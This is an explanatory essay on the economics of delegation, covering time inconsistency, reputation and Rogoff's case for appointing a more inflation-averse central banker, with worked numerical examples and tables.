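# When a principal gains by giving a more cautious agent authority it cannot override

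## The question and the terms it needs

In economics and political science, delegation is the transfer of a decision from whoever holds it, the principal, to someone else, the agent. Legislatures delegate to agencies, and shareholders delegate to managers. The agent can be a person, an institution or, in recent work, an AI system. Most of the theory treats the agent's own goals as the main drawback of delegation. An agent with different goals will use its authority to pursue them, so the principal has to select the agent, monitor it, reward or punish it, and put up with whatever disobedience remains. Economists call these burdens agency costs. Giandomenico Majone's *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998) sets out the usual account, in which delegation makes sense only if its benefits exceed these costs. This seems to imply that a principal should choose an agent whose goals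 are close to its own and keep the right to reverse what the agent does.

Some models lead to the opposite advice. In the best known, *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation than the society does. The arrangement works only if the government leaves the banker alone when it most wants to step in. Whether a principal gains by giving a decision to someone who wants something different, and giving up the right to take it back, depends mostly on why the principal is delegating.

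### The terms in one example

Tom drives to a party. He knows that by midnight he will have drunk too much and will want to drive home anyway, so on arrival he gives his car keys to the host, Ruth, and asks her to keep them whatever he says later. Tom is the principal and Ruth is the agent. *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (Schelling, 1984) lists giving up one's car keys among the ways people manage their own conduct, along with ordering lunch in advance and asking for a hotel room without a television.

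If Tom had kept the keys, he would have had discretion, the freedom to choose whatever action looks best at the time. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977) defines a discretionary policy similarly, as choosing whatever is best given the current situation. *Rules versus Discretion* (Barro 1984) treats discretion as the limiting case of a contract, in which a person promises only to do whatever will best serve his objectives later. Barro remarks that such promises are easy to enforce. A commitment, by contrast, restricts its maker's future choices in a way he cannot undo at will.

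A commitment can fix either an action or who will choose the action. Tom could have left the car at home, but then he couldn't have driven even if he drank nothing. Because he gave Ruth the keys instead, she can hand them back if he doesn't drink. Governments have the same reason to let someone decide rather than set a rule in advance. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff doubts that the designers of a law could plan for every type of economic shock. He points out that economists in 1960 had a much poorer idea of how to respond to an oil shock than they had by the 1980s. A vaguer law would leave room to respond to surprises, but also room for abuse.

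An override is the principal's act of reversing the agent's decision or dismissing the agent. Tom overrides Ruth if he gets the keys back at midnight against her judgement. If she gives in at the first request, overriding her is easy and handing over the keys has achieved nothing. But he may have to go through something unpleasant to get them back, such as a scene in front of the other guests. Public bodies can be overridden too. When the German Cartel Office refused the merger of Daimler-Benz and MBB, the Minister of Economics overruled it. Majone describes the case as rather exceptional, but the minister already had the power to do this, and companies considering a merger could know that.

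Schelling was interested in whether someone in Ruth's position, who has promised to help restrain a friend, may ethically keep that promise after the friend releases her from it. In his 1982 lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, he observed that in familiar cases people side with the friend's earlier, sober self, because they will have to explain themselves to that self tomorrow. The economic models instead require that Ruth will hold out and that anyone whose behaviour depends on this expects her to.

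Someone with only a veto can keep the default in place but cannot choose an alternative. If Ruth can only refuse Tom the keys, she can stop him from driving, and the car stays where it is. She has authority over the action itself if she decides how he gets home, whether by taxi or with a neighbour.

### Three reasons to hand a decision over

The most obvious reason to delegate is that the agent knows more. A health ministry has no time to learn what its drug regulator knows, so it lets the regulator decide. Majone thinks this explanation is weaker than it looks, because politicians write very detailed tax law when they want to and can hire consultants when they need expertise. A principal that needs only knowledge, then, might buy advice and keep the decision. If it does delegate to use the agent's knowledge, any difference in their goals works against the principal. The textbook chapter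 *Delegation* (2013) uses "bureaucratic drift" for the possibility that policy departs from what the legislature wanted. If no other consideration applies, the principal wants the agent whose goals are nearest its own, a result known as the ally principle.

Another reason to give an agent authority is that people put more work into a proposal if they expect it to stand. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They argue that giving an agent more real authority promotes its initiative but reduces the principal's control somewhat. The right to override does harm here because the fear of reversal discourages the agent. The agent's different goals are still a drawback that the principal tolerates.

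That last claim needs a small qualification. Ball and Gao (2024) study a biased agent that the principal has to motivate to gather information. The best list of permitted actions can have a cap, which restrains the bias, and a gap, which makes staying uninformed less attractive to the agent. In settings like this, the agent's goals affect how much it learns, and a little bias might help because an agent with more at stake has more reason to find out the facts. But the principal values the information and would happily take the same information from an agent that shared its goals.

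The remaining reason is Tom's. He does not trust the choice he will make later. In the general case Schelling describes, a person's preferences about an action have changed by the time he must act, and he would choose differently if he could settle the matter early. This differs from a change of mood. Someone who is not hungry after breakfast can still order a sensible dinner, because he wants his evening appetite to govern the evening meal. Someone looking forward to a late film makes sure the hotel room has a television, while someone with a problem of self-command asks for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch the film. Schelling says he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

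Tom's preferences change during the evening, but a principal can distrust its later choice even if its preferences stay the same. *Time Consistency*, an online primer from Money and Banking, gives the example of ransoms. A large payment may free the hostages in one kidnapping, but a record of large payments encourages more kidnappings. Before a kidnapping, a government wants kidnappers to believe that it will refuse to pay. Once someone is captive, it wants to pay, though it may care about hostages exactly as much as it did before. Economists call a situation time inconsistent when the plan that is best in advance is no longer the one its maker wants to carry out later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Kydland and Prescott showed that a government with fixed and agreed objectives can run into this problem, and they stated explicitly that short-sightedness is not the cause.

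A difference in goals is useful in itself only here. If Ruth wanted exactly what Tom wants at midnight, she would give him the keys, and he might as well have kept them. She is useful because she disagrees with him at that hour. But she agrees with the sober Tom, which makes the example less strange than the ransom case. In the ransom case, the government's values never change, so a negotiator whose own values lead him to refuse to pay has to give less weight to the present hostages, or more to future victims, than the government ever does. In the economic models, the principal often picks an agent it disagrees with at every moment, and does better as a result.

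The agent's different goal substitutes for a promise that nobody can enforce. If Ruth could bind herself mechanically to keep the keys until morning, her own wishes about Tom's driving would not matter. The Money and Banking primer defines a policy as time consistent if a future policymaker lacks either the opportunity or the incentive to renege. The principal loses the opportunity by giving up the override, and chooses an agent whose goals give it no incentive to renege. If the government appoints a tough negotiator but remains free to dismiss him, kidnappers will consider the government's incentives rather than his.

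Majone thinks the need for credible commitment is probably the main reason governments now delegate to independent bodies, ahead of gaining expertise, saving legislators' time and shifting blame. He gives the example of American utilities, which were mostly regulated by their own cities through the nineteenth century. Once a utility has built its network, politicians can push prices below long-run cost, because the equipment has little use elsewhere. Companies that expect this invest less. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states created utility commissions, and some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investment. This is an imperfect example of a principal limiting its own power, since the states acted and the cities lost the power, but the fear of a later decision is the same.

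In practice, the reasons for delegating are mixed, and it can be hard for an observer to tell which one applies. Franchino (2002) tried to separate delegation for efficiency from delegation for credibility in 601 provisions of European Community legislation. Statutory constraints on the European Commission were associated more with credibility than with efficiency. So a legislature that delegates to make its policy credible may still constrain the agent.

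### Squared loss and two kinds of caution

To compare an agent's choice with the principal's, the models need a measure of how bad a decision is. Most of them use a squared loss. Let *a* be the action taken and *s* the action that would have been ideal in the circumstances. The loss is then

(*a* − *s*)².

The loss is the square of the miss, so a miss of two units gives a loss of 4 and a miss of three gives a loss of 9. Doubling the miss quadruples the loss, and overshooting is as bad as undershooting by the same amount. When the size of the miss varies, the average loss equals the square of the average miss plus the variance, a standard measure of spread. Someone who always misses by 2 has an average loss of 4. Someone who is exactly right half of the time and misses by 4 the other half has the same average miss, but an average loss of 8. Later models use this property to compare a steady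 bias with erratic results. Economists like squared losses partly because they make the algebra easy, but squared losses describe some harms poorly. For example, building a flood wall a metre too low is usually a worse mistake than building it a metre too high.

With a loss function it becomes possible to say what a cautious agent is, and the word turns out to cover two things. Suppose that on another evening Ruth pours Tom's wine. Let *s* be the number of glasses that would suit the occasion if wine had no after-effects, say four at an ordinary dinner and eight at a wedding. The after-effects cost the square of the number of glasses drunk, multiplied by a weight *w*, so the total loss is

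(*a* − *s*)² + *w a*²,

and the best number of glasses is *s*/(1 + *w*). Tom, thinking about it soberly, has a weight of 1. He would choose two glasses at the dinner and four at the wedding.

One cautious host gives the after-effects a heavier weight of 3, so she pours one glass at the dinner and two at the wedding. Another weighs the after-effects as Tom does but always stops one glass short of what he would choose, so she pours one at the dinner and three at the wedding. Someone who saw only the dinner could not tell them apart. The heavier weight makes the first host respond less to the occasion, so the gap between her choice and Tom's grows as the occasion gets bigger. The second host's constant pull toward a smaller action lowers every choice by the same amount, so she responds to the occasion as much as Tom does. In monetary economics, where the usual word for cautious is "conservative",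 Svensson (1995) distinguishes the corresponding kinds of central bank in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. A "weight-conservative" bank puts extra weight on stabilising inflation, and an "inflation target-conservative" bank aims at a lower rate.

Caution of either kind is different from better information, though people often confuse the two. A cautious agent, in the sense used here, would still choose differently from the principal after they had shared everything they knew. If Ruth pours less because she has read the label and knows that the wine is unusually strong, she only has to tell Tom and he will agree, so she is not being cautious in this sense.

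Caution also differs from risk aversion about money, which means preferring a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payout. Risk aversion concerns the spread of outcomes and does not necessarily favor smaller actions. A risk-averse town may well build the bigger flood wall. With a squared loss, the principal dislikes spread too, so this dislike does not distinguish the cautious agent from the principal. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz (2004) examined the assumptions behind the standard delegation models and found that surprisingly few results depend on risk aversion. Many more depended on a little-noticed assumption that the amount of uncertainty stays the same whichever policy the decision-maker picks.

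### Rational expectations

In the ransom example the government's trouble began with what kidnappers expected it to do. The monetary models have the same structure, with workers and firms in place of kidnappers, and they need an assumption about how people form expectations. The usual one is rational expectations: people use what they know about the economy and about the decision-maker, and their forecasts are correct on average. Kydland and Prescott write it for inflation as

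*xᵉ* = E*x*,

where *xᵉ* is the inflation rate that people expect and E*x* is the mathematical average of the rates that could occur.

The assumption of rational expectations rules out a decision-maker who fools people the same way again and again, but it doesn't require anyone to foresee the future. Suppose a friend arrives between ten and thirty minutes late, twenty on average, with no detectable pattern. Guests who expect him twenty minutes late will be wrong on most evenings, sometimes by ten minutes, but their expectation is still rational because they don't consistently expect him too early or too late.

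The older approach assumed that people extrapolate mechanically from past prices, so a new decision-maker would change expectations only slowly, as its record built up. Kydland and Prescott objected that a change of administration can alter expectations immediately, because people know something about what the new administration wants. This matters for delegation because, if expectations respond to who holds the authority, an appointment can have effects before the agent has done anything.

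Kydland and Prescott acknowledged that it was not yet settled how well the assumption describes real people. They cited a statistical test by Thomas Sargent that supported rational expectations, but a study by Hirsch and Lovell had measured expectations directly and found that forecast errors were systematically related to past sales. Kydland and Prescott replied that the survey measurements might be biased, and that people would stop making the error once the pattern became known. The first reply is a conjecture about the data. The second assumes that people learn from published findings about their own mistakes, which is plausible for firms with money at stake but less so for everyone else. Kydland and Prescott's own argument did not need the full assumption, because it was enough that people could partly predict what the policymaker would do.

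## Why a well-meaning principal can do worse with a free hand

Kydland and Prescott's argument against discretion began, according to their own footnote, as an attempt to show that optimal control theory would still work for economic policy when people have rational expectations. Optimal control is the mathematics that engineers use to steer rockets. At each moment the controller picks the best action given the present state of the system and the fact that it will pick later actions the same way. Kydland and Prescott noticed that this method did not give the best available results, but at first they considered that a minor problem. After further thought, prompted largely by criticism from the economist Christopher Sims, they concluded that the method is the wrong tool for economic planning. People respond to what they expect the controller to do next, whereas a rocket's path depends only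 on what the controller has done so far.

### The two-period argument

Two periods are enough to show the difficulty. The government sets a policy *g*₁ now and *g*₂ later, and citizens make decisions *x*₁ now and *x*₂ later. Everyone agrees on a measure of social welfare, *S*, which depends on all four. Because citizens look ahead, *x*₁ depends on *g*₂ as well as *g*₁.

If the government could settle *g*₂ at the start, it would consider the policy's direct effect on welfare, its effect on what people do in period 2, and its effect on what people do in period 1 because they see it coming. If the government waits until period 2, people have already made their early decisions and nothing can change them, so it ignores that last effect. A government that waits therefore chooses *g*₂ so that

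∂*S*/∂*g*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*g*₂) = 0,

where each fraction measures how much the upper quantity changes when the lower one rises slightly. A government that plans ahead adds another term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

(∂*x*₁/∂*g*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

The part before the brackets is how much early private decisions change when people expect a different later policy. The part in brackets is what society gains or loses from that change. If either is zero, the government loses nothing by waiting.

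Kydland and Prescott illustrate this with houses on a flood plain. To put numbers on their example, suppose that 100 families would each gain 2 from living beside a river, that flooding would do 5 of damage to each house, and that levees would cost the country's taxpayers 300. It would be best if nobody lived there, because the families would gain only 200 together. If they were sure that no levees were coming, they would stay away. But once 100 houses are standing, a government that cares about its citizens will spend 300 on levees to prevent 500 of damage. The families expect this, so they build their houses. One house would not justify the levees, so each family is counting on the others to build too. Society ends up 100 worse off than if the government had banned building there or had been unable to build levees.

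The loss disappears if the expectation of future levees doesn't affect where families choose to live. It also disappears if families must pay for the levees themselves, because each would then owe 3 for a gain of 2 and would stay away. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, describes the general conditions similarly: expectations about future policy must influence private choices, and those choices must affect other people.

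Patents have the same structure. Once someone has invented a product, society does best if anyone may copy it. Barro describes how a government with complete discretion would cancel all existing patents, supposedly just this once, and go on issuing new ones. Inventors would then expect their new patents to be cancelled too. Hardly anyone recommends this policy. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the cost of monopoly. Kydland and Prescott complained that economists reasoned this way about patents but not about inflation.

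The same argument has been applied to constitutions. A majority of workers, as the principal, might rationally want a constitution that prevents them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because people who expect to keep their savings save more, and the additional capital raises the workers' own wages.

### Neither short-sighted nor ignorant

The government that builds the levees may count every future year in which they keep the houses dry, so the loss does not come from short-sightedness. According to Kydland and Prescott, it arises because nothing makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their policy affected people's earlier decisions. By then, the policymaker is right to treat those decisions as past.

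A government with good intentions can also do worse with a free hand. Chari (1988), in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, describes an economy of identical consumers whose government wants only to make them better off. Consumers can use their goods now or store them at a return, and the government needs revenue later. It would rather not tax wages, because this discourages work. Suppose stored goods grow by a quarter. A government that can commit will tax the total at 20 percent. Savers then get back what they put in, and in Chari's model they save everything. A government that cannot commit will take all the stored goods, because by then the tax can no longer discourage saving. Consumers foresee this and save nothing, so the government must raise all its revenue from wages. Stokey adds that the harmony of interests in such models is partly an illusion, because the households have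 symmetrical goals but each cares about its own welfare, so they do not act as a team.

Milton Friedman had argued for rules in 1948 on different grounds. As Kydland and Prescott describe it, his argument depended on ignorance about how strongly policies work and when. A central bank that fights a recession with measures that take effect a year later may feed a boom. Stokey also finds in Friedman a concern with protecting the public from misguided, greedy or short-sighted officials. Neither view gives an obvious reason to restrict a policymaker who is both competent and benevolent. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to that policymaker, and better forecasting does not weaken it as it does Friedman's.

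Their practical advice still drew partly on Friedman. They thought it safer to keep money growth and tax rates constant until economists had a tested theory of business cycles. This is an argument from ignorance. After that, they suggested, Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years, a delay that would make discretion almost impossible.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated what happens when a government uses a tax credit to steady business investment and nobody recognises the problem. Statisticians estimate how firms respond to the credit, the government chooses the best policy given that estimate, firms adapt to the new policy, and the statisticians estimate again. In one simulation, performance improved in the first two rounds but deteriorated after the third. The process settled on a policy that was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone.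 The difference was equivalent to the variables being about 10 percent away from their targets on average. In another simulation, the process never settled, and the fluctuations grew with each round. Kydland and Prescott chose the government's goals and some features of the economy themselves, so the simulations show that this can happen but don't show how often it does.

### The running example

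A small model of inflation contains the whole argument and allows later comparisons between arrangements. Let *p* be inflation, *pᵉ* the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages, and *y* the amount by which output exceeds its normal level. Output rises above normal only if inflation is higher than people expected:

*y* = *p* − *pᵉ*.

Society would like output to be 1 above normal and inflation to be zero. Its loss is

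(*y* − 1)² + *p*².

The central bank shares this loss exactly and chooses *p* after people have formed their expectations. If it promises zero inflation and keeps the promise, output stays at its normal level and the loss is 1.

Once people expect zero, however, the bank's loss is (*p* − 1)² + *p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0.5. Output rises to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.5. Society gains from the surprise, so a benevolent bank will want to produce it.

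People who know what the bank wants will not expect zero inflation. If they expect 0.5, the bank's best choice is 0.75, and if they expect 0.75, it is 0.875. In general, the best choice is (1 + *pᵉ*)/2, halfway between expected inflation and 1. Expectations are correct only when expected and actual inflation both equal 1. At that point, a little more inflation would do as much harm as the extra output would do good, so the bank has no reason to raise inflation further. Output is back to normal and the loss is 2.

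| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps a promise of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bank surprises people who expected zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discretion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bank chooses zero when people expect 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

Discretion therefore produces an inflation bias of 1, meaning extra average inflation with no gain in output. The bank can't fix this by delivering zero inflation for one period. As the last row shows, if people expect inflation of 1, delivering zero causes a recession and doubles the loss. The bank has to inflate just to keep output at its normal level. Good intentions help only if people know about them and believe them before agreeing their wages.

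The bias comes from society's wish for output above normal. If society were content with normal output, the bank would do best to set inflation at half the rate people expected, so expectations could be correct only if inflation were zero. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, attribute the wish to existing distortions such as income taxes and unemployment benefits, which can lead people to work less than would be best for everyone.

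They also point out that governments are tempted to create unexpected inflation because it reduces the real value of their debt. With American public debt at around $1 trillion in 1981, an extra 1 percent of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, slightly more than the $8 billion it raised that year by creating money. So the bias can arise without a link between inflation and employment, as long as the government gains from the surprise in some other way.

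*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) uses the discretionary outcome to explain how monetary authorities actually behave. In their account, average inflation is too high and depends on factors such as the normal level of unemployment and how much society dislikes unemployment and inflation.

### Three problems that look alike

Like the government in the ransom case, the central bank in the running example has constant preferences, but other people anticipate its choice. Tom's problem was that his preferences changed during the evening. Strotz (1955) brought that problem into economics in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. As Chari recounts, Strotz also showed that a person acting alone with constant tastes will want to stick to the original plan. The central bank wants to abandon its plan only because other people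 are making decisions too.

A common form of changing preference is present bias, in which a person gives extra weight to the present. Suppose Anna rates the effort of going to the gym at 6 and the later health benefit at 8, but counts anything in the future at half its value. On Sunday she plans to go on Monday, because both are in the future and she compares 3 with 4. On Monday the effort counts in full, so she compares 6 with 4 and stays at home, regardless of what anyone else expects.

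Groups can have this problem too. Robert Pollak (1968) studied generations with different preferences, each choosing what it liked best given what later generations would do. Kydland and Prescott point out that this gives a consistent plan, but in their two-period example it isn't the best one.

A principal can also make mistakes. A central bank may misread the economy, or a minister may believe a bad forecast. This isn't time inconsistency, because the principal would carry out its original plan if it understood the situation correctly. A rule might still help if the principal makes enough mistakes, as Friedman argued.

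These problems call for different remedies. When others anticipate the principal's choice, a commitment works only if they know about it before they act. A secret promise of zero inflation would not change wages. But a savings rule that locks up Anna's money works even if nobody else knows about it. A principal that makes mistakes mostly needs better information or advice. It should also want to be able to reverse a decision when it discovers an error, whereas the other two problems give a principal a reason to give up that ability.

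In practice these problems occur together. Stokey analyses a government that switches at random between being far-sighted and short-sighted. The public cannot count on the far-sighted type staying in power, so even a good government has to distort its own policy to offset what a bad one may do. If bad governments are likely enough, a simple rule is better, because it restrains them a great deal and does little harm under good ones. Stokey also suspects that many of the worst policy blunders come from incompetence or special interests rather than the time-consistency problem. If she is right, Kydland and Prescott's argument explains fewer bad policies than one might expect from how well known it is.

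### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

The running example treats the central bank's choice as a single event. A real central bank makes a similar choice year after year, and people remember what it did. The main alternative to a formal commitment is therefore a reputation that the bank wants to keep.

In Barro and Gordon's model, people keep believing the bank's announcements as long as inflation turns out as they expected. If the bank surprises them, they expect the discretionary rate for one period and then trust the bank again. The bank compares what it gains from a surprise today with what it loses from a period of distrust.

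In the running example, breaking a promise of zero inflation reduces today's loss from 1 to 0.5. But people then expect inflation of 1 in the next period, which raises that period's loss from 1 to 2. A bank patient enough to give next period's loss at least half the weight of today's will therefore keep its promise without any formal commitment.

Barro and Gordon's own loss function gives a less favourable result. In their model, the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation equals the later penalty, so a bank that discounts the future at all will break it. The best inflation rate the bank can sustain lies between zero and the discretionary rate. If it gives the next period half the weight of this one, that best rate is a third of the discretionary rate. Barro and Gordon expect inflation to rise in wartime, because governments then discount the future more heavily and so value a good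 reputation less.

But too many outcomes are possible. In the running example, a bank that gives the next period half the weight of the current one can sustain any inflation rate between 0 and 1. Suppose everyone expects 0.6. The bank could lower its loss by 0.08 with a surprise, but the period of distrust that followed would raise its loss by 0.32 in today's terms, so it delivers 0.6. Everyone's expectations are correct and nobody has a reason to change, although zero would be better for all. Barro and Gordon avoid this problem by letting the bank announce the best sustainable rate and assuming that people then expect it.

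They admit that they have no satisfactory answer to how long distrust lasts. If people forgave at once, the bank would have no reason to keep inflation low. Permanent distrust looks ideal in the basic model, because the threat always works and so never has to be carried out. But if inflation also depends on events the bank cannot control, people will sometimes punish it for bad luck, and very long punishments then do serious harm. Halac and Yared, in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, include such punishments in their model. Their central bank faces political pressure that the public can't observe, and extreme pressure can push the economy into a temporary period of high inflation. The threat of that period keeps inflation low the rest of the time.

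Chari finds a further weakness in the beliefs that such arrangements depend on. For these arrangements to work, a small departure from the expected policy has to cause a large, abrupt change in what people believe, so a government that changes its policy for good reasons could lose people's trust in the same way. And because the departures that people would punish never occur while the arrangement is working, it is often impossible to tell from past data how they would react.

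Reputation also restrains the bank only while it has future trust to protect. In the last period of a relationship with a known end, it has none, so it uses its discretion. People expect this, so good behaviour in the period before earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Reputation can restrain a principal with a free hand, but the principal cannot count on it.

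### Lasting inflation in a fuller model

The simple models don't show how large the inflation bias might be or how it develops over time. *Monetary Policy without Commitment* (Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, 2025), which Rogoff co-wrote, addresses both questions with a version of the New Keynesian model, the standard framework in which firms change their prices only occasionally.

Firms in the model have market power, so they produce and hire too little, and a benevolent central bank would like to stimulate the economy. Firms that can change their prices foresee the stimulus and raise them. Other firms' prices are stuck, so inflation drives prices apart. Customers then buy too much from firms with outdated low prices, and too many workers make those goods. Inflation settles at the level where this waste makes further stimulus no longer worthwhile. If the bank could commit to its future policy,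 long-run inflation would always be zero. Because it cannot, inflation is permanently positive and rises with firms' market power and the cost of hiring.

Afrouzi and colleagues model an economy with realistic values for its main features and 2 percent inflation at the start. A permanent increase in the cost of hiring then raises long-run inflation to 6 percent. Inflation first jumps to 6.6 percent and takes seven months to come within a quarter point of its new level. The welfare loss is equivalent to about 0.5 percent of consumption, and a central bank committed to 2 percent would have avoided almost all of it. Afrouzi and colleagues expect weaker globalisation and growing fiscal pressure to make inflating more tempting in the coming decade.

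The size of these effects deserves some caution. In the model, long-run inflation triples when the payroll tax rate moves from −14.27 to −14.23 percent (a negative tax is a subsidy), and no economist can measure the burden on hiring that precisely. Afrouzi and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to how far ahead firms look when they set prices, which cancels most of the stimulus. They acknowledge that both the effects and the value of commitment would be smaller if inflation had a stronger lasting influence on the economy. With the usual simplification, which approximates the model around zero inflation, the same disturbance raises long-run inflation to about 10 percent instead of 6, and the overshooting disappears.

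Two assumptions also make commitment look more valuable. The model rules out reputation, because the bank and the firms respond only to current economic conditions and never to whether the bank kept its word. Nothing unexpected happens apart from one permanent change, so a central bank bound to 2 percent never faces a temporary shock it would have been useful to offset.

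## The conservative central banker

A central bank tied to a fixed inflation rate can't help when something unexpected hits the economy. Rogoff gives the example of a country that suddenly has to prepare for war. A burst of unexpected inflation would reduce the real value of the government's debts just when it needs the revenue, but a rule of zero inflation forbids this. Discretion allows it but also produces an inflation bias in every year of peace. Rogoff's solution is to give discretion to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. The government then has to weigh the two effects named in the subtitle of Rogoff's 1983 draft, *Inflation Gains Versus Stabilization Costs*.

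### The running example with shocks

Let output in the running example also depend on a supply shock *e* (unrelated to the small raised letter in *pᵉ*, which marks an expectation):

*y* = *p* − *pᵉ* + *e*.

Suppose the shock is +2 or −2 with equal probability, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 4. A jump in the price of oil would be a negative shock, and a very good harvest would be a positive one. People agree on their wages before the shock, and the central bank sets inflation after seeing it.

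Society's loss is still (*y* − 1)² + *p*². The government appoints a banker who instead minimises

(*y* − 1)² + *w p*².

A banker with a weight *w* of 1 shares society's goals, and a higher weight makes the banker more cautious. Once people have formed their expectations, the banker's best choice is

*p* = (1 + *pᵉ* − *e*)/(1 + *w*).

Because the shock averages zero, expectations are correct on average only if *pᵉ* = 1/*w*. Substituting this into the banker's choice gives

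*p* = 1/*w* − *e*/(1 + *w*) and *y* = *we*/(1 + *w*).

A heavier weight therefore lowers average inflation, which is what society wanted from the appointment. But it also makes the banker respond less to shocks. A banker who shares society's weight offsets half of each shock to output, while one with a weight of 2 offsets only a third.

Society judges the results by its own loss function, not the banker's. Its expected loss is

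1 + 1/*w*² + 4(1 + *w*²)/(1 + *w*)².

The first term, 1, is the loss from average output falling short of what society wants, which no banker can change. The next term is the loss from the inflation bias, and the last is the loss from inflation and output varying from year to year.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Variance of inflation | Variance of output | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
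| Banker with society's weight (*w* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Best banker (*w* ≈ 1.9) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1.72 | 3.47 |
| Banker with *w* = 2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| Banker with *w* = 5 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2.78 | 3.93 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Binding rule adjusted to every shock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The best banker closes about half of the gap in loss between discretion and the ideal rule. That rule would set inflation at −*e*/2, which offsets half of every shock but includes no extra inflation meant to push average output above normal. To use it, society would have to describe every possible shock in advance and then be unable to break the rule. A simpler rule of zero inflation in all circumstances would give a loss of 5, the same as a banker who cares only about inflation and worse than discretion.

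### Why the best weight is higher than society's but not unlimited

Rogoff proved that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. His proof uses the envelope theorem, which here implies that a small departure from the best response to shocks does almost no harm.

A banker with a weight of 1 responds to shocks exactly as society would like, so a slightly different response does hardly any harm. But average inflation is well above what society wants, so even a small reduction is worth having. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.1 reduces the loss from the bias by 0.174 and raises the loss from variability by only 0.005.

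The same reasoning applies to a banker who cares only about inflation. This banker keeps average inflation at zero, so a slight increase would add almost nothing to society's loss. The banker also ignores shocks, so even a slight response to them would clearly reduce that loss. If the banker's weight on inflation falls from infinity to 100, the inflation bias adds 0.0001 to society's loss, but better responses to shocks subtract 0.078. The best weight must therefore lie between society's own and infinity.

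How cautious the banker should be depends on how large the shocks are compared with the bias. In the running example, the best weight would be about 3.2 if the variance of the shock were 1 instead of 4, and about 1.3 if it were 16. Without shocks, a banker who cared only about inflation would be ideal, because there would be nothing to respond to.

The government only needs to get the banker's weight on inflation roughly right. With a shock variance of 4, any weight between 1.5 and 2.5 gives a loss within 0.06 of the minimum. But a banker with a weight above about 5.6 leaves society worse off than one who shares its goals. In a bad year, when the shock is −2, the banker who cares only about inflation lets output fall 2 below normal, and society's loss is 9.

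The banker's caution helps only because people expect it when they agree their wages, and it does harm whenever the banker has to respond to a shock. Putting a heavier weight on inflation has both effects. An inflation target or a contract may be able to provide the benefit without the harm.

### What happens without a bias

The case for a cautious banker disappears if society's target for output is its normal level. Society's loss is then *y*² + *p*², and average inflation is zero whatever weight the banker puts on inflation. The only remaining loss comes from variability. It is 2 if the banker has society's weight and 2.22 if the banker's weight is 2. The best banker therefore shares society's goals, as the ally principle predicts.

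This doesn't mean that a principal needs an inflation bias, in the narrow sense, to gain from a cautious agent. Hefeker and Zimmer (2011), in *Central Bank Independence and Conservatism under Uncertainty*, use a model in which nobody wants output above normal and average inflation is zero. Firms in the model set prices with future inflation in mind, and shocks to their costs fade gradually. It follows from their formulas that, if the banker's goals are known and the government can't interfere, the best weight on inflation is society's own weight divided by

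1 − *βρ*,

where *β* is the value people put on the next period relative to this one and *ρ* is the fraction of a shock that carries over to it. If half of each shock carries over and people hardly discount the future, the best banker puts about twice society's weight on inflation. When people know that such a banker will respond firmly to the rest of the shock next year, they raise prices less this year. A government acting year by year would ignore this effect. It is still a problem of time inconsistency, but it affects how the government responds to shocks instead of how much inflation there is on average.

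### Why the government regrets its choice and repeats it

The government will often dislike what its banker does. Suppose it has appointed a banker with a weight of 2, people expect inflation of 0.5, and the shock is −2. The banker sets inflation at 1.17, but with wages already agreed, society would prefer 1.75. Rogoff describes Congress sincerely complaining in such a case that interest rates are too high. He argues that Congress will reappoint the banker anyway, because the public will then expect lower inflation in the next period. The arrangement works only if Congress can't overrule the banker.

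A central banker who is more patient than the government can also be useful, because a patient banker cares more about protecting a reputation for low inflation. Rogoff suggests that long terms in office would make central bankers look further ahead, and he credits Guido Tabellini with the idea that overlapping terms could extend the bank's horizon. Overlapping terms require a committee, though, and Rogoff thinks the public might find group decisions harder to predict. A patient banker would not have to dislike inflation more than society does, but the arrangement would have the usual weaknesses of relying on reputation.

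### When people are unsure what the banker wants

*Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* points out that Rogoff's model assumes that the government and the private sector know the banker's preferences. Suppose that, in the running example, the government appoints a banker with a weight of 2, but the public thinks the banker shares society's weight of 1. People expect inflation of 1 and get 0.67 on average. Output is then a third below normal on average, and society's loss is 4.44. Society would have been better off with a less cautious banker, because it bears the drawbacks of caution without the lower inflation expectations that were supposed to offset them.

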